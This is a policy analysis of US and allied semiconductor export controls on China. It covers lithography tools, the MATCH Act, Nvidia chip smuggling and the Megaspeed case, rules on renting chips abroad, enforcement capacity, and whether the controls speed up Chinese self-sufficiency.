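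China is closer to making its own DUV machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Yuliangsheng designed it for 28-nanometre chips, but multipatterning could let it make chips with smaller features. A machine still being tested is far from ready to run day and night with consistent results.

Chinese companies are stronger in other tools. Naura makes etching and deposition equipment and unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Hwatsing is the leading domestic maker of polishing machines. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Beijing expects chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

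### What the current rules leave open

**Older immersion machines.** Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in China, according to IO+. Many of these sales were legal because the buyer said the machine was for an older process, but the same immersion machine can print a 28-nanometre layer in one pass or part of a 7-nanometre layer in several. The rules largely apply to individual factories, so a company can own both restricted and unrestricted ones. Lawmakers are concerned that Chinese companies buy tools for older plants and later move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

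Lithography machines need replacement parts, adjustments and software updates. The 2022 rule keeps Americans from working in advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers can still work there if their governments permit it.

Chinese toolmakers like Naura have to buy or develop thousands of precision parts. BIS already restricts American parts for many Chinese-made tools, but similar parts are often available from companies in other countries.

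Export rules cannot remove the equipment already in China, and there may be more than enough of it to make AI chips. If SMIC made all of Huawei's 2026 dies, using about 8,500 wafers a month, and each wafer went through an immersion lithography machine 60 times, it would need about 510,000 passes a month. A machine that can expose 250 wafers an hour, and averages half that speed, makes about 90,000 passes a month, so six machines would be enough.

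That estimate is rough, and lower yields could raise it several times over, but it suggests that a ban on new lithography machines would do little to reduce Huawei's current output. A much larger industry would be easier to constrain. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes around 15 million H100-equivalents a year. With dies only 20 percent denser than the Ascend 950's and no other improvement, that would take roughly 80,000 wafers a month and 55 immersion machines. China already has that many machines, but they also make chips for phones, cars and other products. A ban on servicing existing machines could therefore matter more than a ban on selling new ones. Even then, China could keep making AI chips for some time by taking parts from machines that make less important chips.

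### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close several of these gaps. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced it in the House in April 2026. Its backers in the House and Senate include Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

The original bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China, even for making older chips, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. It would also ban sales of cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Further restrictions would cover every chip factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC, so these companies could no longer order a tool for an older plant and then move it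 to another.

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved it by 36 votes to 8, as BillTrack50 records. The rewritten text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works in stages:

1. Federal agencies have 90 days to identify the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. One question they must consider is whether China can already produce a comparable tool in large numbers.
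2. The government asks allies to control those tools throughout China, to presume denial for sales to the listed factories, and to require a licence for servicing there.
3. If an ally does not act in time, Commerce applies American controls to its companies. It can do so by removing their existing exemptions or by restricting the American parts they use.
4. Commerce may lift those controls once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them if the ally later weakens its rules.

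The agencies also have to consider components, including light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. Covering these would help close the gap left for Chinese toolmakers. The text does not list hybrid bonders. The agencies could add them, but the case for doing so weakens if Naura's version proves as good as Besi's.

The committee gave allies 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension. The defence bill that now contains the measure restores the original 150 days. It also requires a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories. Foreign-owned factories in China are exempt, and the rules expire after five years, according to Stan (2026) in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*.

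### The sponsors' case

FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would close the gap between American and allied rules. When only American toolmakers have to turn down a Chinese factory's order, a Japanese or Dutch competitor may take it, and the United States then loses the sale without stopping the factory.

They also see lithography as unusually easy to control, because so few companies make the machines. IO+ quotes FDD Action calling DUV "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Moolenaar also argues, in a point aimed at the Dutch, that China will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

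Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, claimed in April that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". That is too strong, because Chinese factories already own hundreds of the machines and would not stop production when the law took effect. The law is more likely to slow their expansion and, if servicing ends, gradually raise their costs.

### Why the Dutch, the EU, ASML and China object

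The Dutch government mainly objects to Washington making the decision. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, likewise said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." The Dutch are coordinating their response with Brussels, Berlin and Paris. If the US bill became law, they would urge Washington not to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

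China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Estimates of its potential losses usually count only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing, but up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) notes that Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose business too.

ASML publicly argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. Other critics say that Chinese engineers cut off from official repairs would take the machines apart, modify them and copy them. ASML and Moolenaar agree that China is trying to replace ASML but disagree about whether continued sales delay that. Beijing's rule on buying domestic equipment shows that it wants Chinese tools whether or not ASML keeps selling. But as long as ASML's machines are available,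 Chinese factories have good reason to use them for their most difficult layers, which gives domestic suppliers less practice.

Beijing has threatened to respond. Its regulations of 7 April 2026 allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's People's Daily Online. Under Chinese decrees adopted this year, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could also face heavy penalties. ASML could therefore have to break either American or Chinese law. China could also restrict exports of critical raw materials, as it has done before.

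### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026, but it had come much closer. The day before, the House and Senate had released separate drafts of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. According to Stan, the two drafts had identical wording on export controls. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Both chambers still had to pass the same bill and send it to the President.

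Days before, the outcome had looked less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said the measure was too broad and might slip to 2027. But on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this "a significant endorsement". Sjoerdsma arrived in Washington on 9 December for two days of lobbying against the bill.

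The defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most powerful AI chips to companies in China. It also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require proof that chips sold abroad had not been smuggled.

If the President signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 to adopt matching controls. Until then, Chinese companies could keep buying DUV machines. At their average rate since 2024, about half a billion dollars a month, they would buy another $2.6 billion worth, and the deadline would give them a strong reason to buy faster.

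## How do restricted chips and computing power still reach Chinese companies?

Chinese developers use more computing power than China can make or legally import. Some of it comes from Nvidia chips that smugglers bring in through other countries. Huawei obtained logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary, and many developers rent chips in foreign data centres. Smuggling restricted chips has been illegal since the controls began, but renting was lawful until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for the largest arrangements.

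### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. For 2024 alone, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, gives a newer and higher estimate of the total: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would raise the total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate stops a year earlier, so the two are compatible.

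The public part of SemiAnalysis' evidence comes from customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in Chinese data as Taiwanese, but in Taiwanese data as an export to Malaysia. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that trade is legal, because the customs category also covers ordinary servers. The Chinese figures may also include licensed H200s, which are made in Taiwan.

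Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China from Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues trace at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. If all of them were Blackwells, they would provide around 500,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, more than half of Huawei's output for the year. The true number could be lower, since some of the servers may have been legal, or higher, since public records capture only part of the trade.

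Smuggled chips are expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". A full rack of 72 chips would cost at least that much at normal prices, so the figure almost certainly refers to a server with eight, whose chips would normally cost about $320,000. Enforcement has not stopped the trade, but buyers who pay several times the usual price get much less computing power for their money.

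### What have prosecutors found?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In a case announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips.

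In March 2026, prosecutors brought a much larger case, charging three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Another defendant, a broker, signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026).

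At $300,000 to $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips. If each counted as one H100, the alleged scheme would account for about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade, or the estimates are too high.

### The Megaspeed investigation

In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

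Accounts differ on why Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe, though both could be true. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that links the halt to the lawyer's intervention. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes it to the Justice Department's request. Senior House Democrats asked Commerce to provide its records by 1 December.

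On 8 December, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the March case. They allege that the executive financed server purchases for Megaspeed and helped coordinate shipments to China, including some to a conglomerate with military ties (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). One set of purchases allegedly involved more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips. The new indictment names three individuals as defendants, not Megaspeed or Nvidia. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government.

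BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after its agents visited the company. Until then, other suppliers had no warning from the list, though an investigation may need time and secrecy.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

American law has barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. Yet in October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

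The nearly three million dies that TSMC made matter more to China's supply than any known smuggling case. Each Huawei 910B contains one logic die, and each 910C contains two. By Epoch AI's count, the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies in total. If one package in five failed during assembly, Huawei would have needed about 3 million dies, and TSMC could have supplied almost all of them. SMIC also made some, so Huawei may have had dies to spare.

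The case showed that foundries' checks on orders could miss the end user. A foundry knows its direct customer and can see the design, but it cannot easily tell who will use the finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published three months after the discovery, therefore relies partly on a physical property of the chip.

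Under the rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished device has fewer than 30 billion transistors. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* notes that the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A recent iPhone processor has about 20 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so the limit separates phone chips from large AI chips fairly well. Counting transistors in the finished device also stops a designer from getting around the limit by ordering several small dies and joining them later.

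In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for an unapproved designer if it, or its ultimate parent, is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence, including China, Singapore and Malaysia. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a new design firm in a neighbouring country, but it also affects genuine start-ups there.

### Why renting chips was legal

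The law on renting computing power predates the AI boom. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries to which it could not ship the chips.

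After 2023, a Chinese company needed a licence to receive restricted chips, even at its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company.

No reliable total exists for this business. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for it. But the business appears to be large. Moonshot expects to take at least twice as long between major models if it loses its overseas computing power. By early November, Nvidia had told its cloud partners that 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China, so a partner could still have rented almost half of its chips to Chinese companies.

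### What does the November 2026 rule require?

The rule covers only the movement of goods, the traditional subject of export law. BIS now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. (In the rule, these chips are called "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".) The requirement applies if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Older chip controls also depend on the location of headquarters.

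"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The country quota in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gives an idea of how small that is:

| | TPP | Number of H100s | Number of B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 limit at a data centre | 12 million | 757 | 222 |
| 2025 quota for a country | 790 million | about 50,000 | about 15,000 |

With 757 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, a developer would need more than five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The limit allows small experiments but makes training a leading model very slow. It also covers linked data centres that work together as one, so a developer cannot get around it by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. Rentals in unconnected data centres seem to count separately. A developer could use these to answer users' questions, but they would be poor for training, which needs constant communication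 between chips.

A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips arrive also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review these applications case by case, while a Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for a foreign data centre faces a presumption of denial, so renting restricted chips abroad remains easier than owning them.

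BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that a website shows each user, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption should help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. To qualify, a data centre has to meet reporting and due-diligence conditions. Checking compliance will be difficult, because the chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

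### Five more countries, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever will use them, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

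For example, Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. Microsoft would still need permission to rent more than 12 million TPP of those chips to a Chinese company. The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. It also makes some sense for enforcement, because BIS can more easily inspect a company's records and punish it in the United States.

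The broader AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few limits, countries such as China that would be refused chips, and a large middle group with quotas. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a country in the middle group could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also controlled the weights (parameters) of some advanced closed models.

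Quotas on how many chips each country could receive would have indirectly limited smuggling and renting. American companies and foreign governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan. Nothing replaced the plan's limits on overseas data centres before the formal repeal in November 2026, which covers both the quotas and the control on model weights.

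### First reactions

Suppliers reacted more strongly than the rule required. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

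Some of this caution may fade once companies obtain licences. For now, it has probably also reduced the supply of chips to customers with no ties to China.

Beijing called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). President Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which is a far stricter policy than the one BIS had published the day before. He promised "tremendous penalties" but said he had not briefed his officials.

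SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and to use foreign chips to run finished models, which would suit the way the limit works. Unless ByteDance and Tencent can get more Nvidia chips in China, this would reverse their plan to train models on Nvidia's chips and run them on Huawei's.

### Can BIS enforce it?

The licence requirement depends on what suppliers and data centres know about their customers. A company headquartered in Singapore may have Chinese founders and investors. BIS expects data centres to look into indirect ownership and control, but a determined customer can hide both. The United States also has limited leverage over a foreign data centre that already has all the chips it needs, because the threat of "future export restrictions" works best against companies that want to keep expanding.

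BIS has warned governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tougher licence requirements. That gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to help enforce the controls, but if they see the rule as unfair, it could also make cooperation with their police harder.

Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China, because the chips never leave the country. Senators had asked Commerce on 12 November to address Chinese companies' American subsidiaries. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access. Without such a law, companies may also challenge parts of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable, and the opinions of 2009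 and 2014 would support that challenge.

BIS is a small agency for its workload. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. BIS has roughly 500 to 600 staff to write rules, process licences and investigate violations in every industry it covers. Grunewald and Fist found in 2025 that a single export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that now need licences are in that region.

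The new rule will also add to the licensing work. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS already had its worst backlog in more than 30 years, and BIS estimated that the 2025 foundry rule alone would bring 375 extra licence applications a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the November rule.

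In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments said that penalties in export-control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A few large settlements account for much of the increase. The $252 million penalty for Applied Materials was larger than BIS's annual budget, but it concerned chipmaking tools sold by a well-known American company that keeps records and can pay. Smuggling through short-lived foreign companies is harder to detect and punish.

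### The suspended Affiliates Rule

New companies are a particular problem for the Entity List because BIS has to identify and list each one. The suspended Affiliates Rule would have covered many of them automatically, because it applies to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It counts indirect ownership and adds the listed owners' shares together, so a business owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would have been covered.

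The rule was still suspended on 9 December 2026. If BIS lets the suspension lapse on 10 January 2027, the rule will take effect again five weeks before the deadline for overseas data centres.

Restoring the rule would help most with subsidiaries that have clear ownership records. It would also catch thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI chips, which is one reason exporters disliked it and Beijing wanted it suspended. It would not cover front companies whose owners have no formal connection to a listed organisation.

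### Location checks and rewards for informants

The Chip Security Act, part of the draft defence bill, would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. One way to do this is to have a trusted server send a coded message to the chip and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within t seconds can be no further away than

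d = 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The check can therefore narrow a chip's location only to a region.

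Nvidia has developed optional software that lets customers check where their chips are, but it opposes building in a "kill switch" that could turn a chip off remotely. In August 2025 the company argued that hackers could exploit kill switches and back doors. Checking a chip's location does not require a kill switch, but it could still give foreign buyers another reason to distrust American chips. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking features in the H20.

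Location reporting also has practical limits. A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet, and chips already in China will not start reporting their location on their own. But if a chip stopped responding, BIS would have a reason to ask its registered owner for an explanation. With one officer in the region, the agency can't learn even that much about most chips today.

Rewards for informants could help expose companies that hide their ownership, because employees and rival suppliers often know about a suspicious order long before an investigator does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of any fine over $1 million that results from their information. A penalty as large as Applied Materials' would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million. But the reward would depend on BIS following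 up the tip and collecting the fine, so the programme would need more investigators to work well, and informants would get nothing if a front company went bankrupt before paying.

Informants would also be more useful than location checks against illegal renting, because a location check can confirm that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre but not who is using it.

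## Do the controls backfire, and would selling chips work better?

Stricter enforcement makes sense only if withholding chips is the right policy. Critics argue that withholding them gives Huawei a protected market and Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry. If the critics are right, the controls are defeating one of their own purposes, which the Congressional Research Service says is to slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient in chips.

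Most people in this debate favour one of three strategies:

- withhold AI chips, memory and chipmaking tools alike;
- sell China chips somewhat behind the best, but withhold memory and tools;
- relax the controls on all three.

### Withhold chips, memory and tools

McGuire supports the first strategy. China cannot make nearly enough computing power for its own developers, so it mostly goes without what it cannot import. On this view, Huawei's low output shows the controls are working and is no reason to loosen them.

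Selling chips to China could also cause American cloud companies to lose customers in other countries. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Chinese cloud companies need their few chips at home. If they could buy plenty from Nvidia, they could send Huawei's chips abroad and offer subsidised data centres to developing countries.

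This strategy would look much worse if Chinese models stayed only months behind American ones even after their developers lost access to smuggled and rented chips. It would also look worse if Chinese production of memory and logic chips grew much faster than expected, because the controls would then have delayed China only briefly.

### Sell older chips, withhold memory and tools

The Trump administration's current rules come closest to the second strategy. BIS considers licences for the H200 but normally refuses them for HBM and the most advanced tools. In July 2025, when the administration decided to let H20 sales resume, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" without getting the best chips.

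The strategy of selling chips depends on developers staying with Nvidia. They write their programs for CUDA, and moving those programs to Huawei's chips takes work. Huawei then has fewer customers, and fewer engineers find and report faults in its software. Because China still lacks the memory and tools to expand chip production quickly, Washington could later use the threat of stopping sales as leverage.

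In the short term, the main difficulty is that Huawei can already sell what it makes. Demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in June 2026, Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press, whose report appears in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and Huawei's average chip in 2026 as 0.59. If selling China one H200 leads Huawei to make k fewer chips, China's supply of computing power changes by

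1 − 0.59 × k H100-equivalents

For China to gain nothing from buying H200s, each one would have to lead Huawei to make about 1.7 fewer chips. To cancel out the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, Huawei would have to make a million fewer chips, two-thirds of its output for 2026. While Huawei has more orders than it can fill, H200 sales probably have almost no effect on how many chips it makes.

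Competition from Nvidia could still hurt Huawei later by forcing it to cut prices, leaving it less money for research. But Huawei does not depend on AI chips to fund its research. It spent about 180 billion yuan (roughly $25 billion) on research and development in 2024, twice the revenue it expects from AI chips in 2026. Competition's effect on CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, may matter more.

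Selling chips also works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials found Lutnick's remark insulting and that it contributed to their decision to discourage purchases of the H20. Even without the insult, a government has good reason to limit what its companies buy if it knows the seller wants the country to become dependent.

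A supplier also has to be reliable for customers to depend on it. Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Geopolitical Monitor, an international affairs publication, argues that Chinese companies have learned that they "cannot reliably build on the US stack". Dependence is useful to Washington because it can threaten to cut off supply, but each cut-off encourages Chinese companies to become less dependent.

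The best evidence that this strategy works would be if companies that received H200s ordered fewer Huawei chips or did less work on CANN. But ByteDance and Tencent plan to use both suppliers, which gives them Nvidia's computing power while they continue to help Huawei improve.

### Relax the controls broadly

*The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, a 2025 RealClearMarkets opinion article by the head of the data-centre company Hydra Host, argues for the third strategy. It says that the controls forced Beijing to pay for a complete alternative to American technology, and that the United States should spread its own hardware, software and standards until they become the default everywhere. Hydra Host would probably benefit from such a policy, but the argument has some force. Nvidia became dominant partly because developers all over the world, many of them Chinese, used CUDA.

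Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a more limited version of the argument, telling the Associated Press that national security came first but that American companies should also compete and maximise exports. By his account, Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggests that Washington's policy could harden now that he has left.

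Some forecasts used to argue for relaxing the controls have proved inaccurate. The Hydra Host article expected Huawei to produce 5 million chips a year by 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate. It expected CXMT to have 15 percent of the world's DRAM production, but the company had 10 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter. It also described Huawei's supply chain as nearly self-sufficient, although most of Huawei's HBM in 2026 is foreign.

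A broad relaxation would also help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. It could again order logic dies from TSMC and memory from SK Hynix, as it did before the controls. Its chips would improve quickly, and it could make far more of them. Nvidia would regain access to the Chinese market but face a much stronger Huawei there and in other countries.

### How much of the Chinese market do domestic chips have?

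The market research firm IDC counted AI chip shipments in China for the first half of 2026, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the main figures. Shipment figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

| Supplier | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
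| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 380,000 | 19% |

The five named Chinese suppliers therefore had 47 percent of the market. Other Chinese companies must account for some of the remaining 19 percent, so the total Chinese share was probably more than half.

Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected a much larger change. It estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent of the market in 2025, and forecast that Nvidia would fall to around 8 percent in 2026 while Huawei rose to 50 percent, according to ABC News. Part of the difference between Bernstein's figures and the other firm's may come from what each counts. Shares of revenue can differ greatly from shares of chips, because a data-centre chip costs several times as much as a graphics card.

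凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent share, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B300. Licensed H200s did not reach mainland China until August, so they can hardly explain the figure. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s if they were all graphics cards just under the American speed limit, and of more than 1.5 million if they were all smuggled Blackwells. Huawei's 572,000 chips were worth roughly 340,000 H100s, so Huawei could be well ahead of Nvidia in computing power or far behind it.

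A rising share also does not show that Chinese production has accelerated. The domestic share of a market is

S = D / (D + M)

where D is the number of domestic chips and M the number of imported ones. Cutting M raises S even if D stays the same. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent from a year earlier, which means that it had shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. If it had done so again in 2026 and nothing else had changed, Nvidia would have had 48 percent of the market and Huawei 23. In that sense, about 5 of Huawei's 28 percentage points come from Nvidia's decline.

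Huawei's own shipments did rise, though, from just over 300,000 to 572,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more than they had a year before. But the AI boom increased demand everywhere, and Huawei could draw on dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung that it had obtained earlier. Growth from either of these sources isn't evidence that Chinese factories are becoming independent.

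### Evidence that the controls speed up self-sufficiency

The most direct evidence comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report on the companies on BIS's restricted lists. It found that listed Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with new Chinese ones. This gave Chinese suppliers orders that might otherwise have gone to American companies, and suppliers need demanding customers to improve.

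*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, cites a second study with a similar result. That study found that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led affected Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. But those controls were much narrower than the current ones. A company that loses access to one component can develop a replacement, but this is much harder if it also loses access to the machines needed to make one.

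China has also put more money into chips since 2022. The third phase of its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, slightly more than the first two phases combined. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for independence.

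More developers are also working on Huawei's software. Geopolitical Monitor notes that DeepSeek has published the code needed to run its models on Huawei's chips with CANN. This saves other users of those models some of the work of switching from CUDA.

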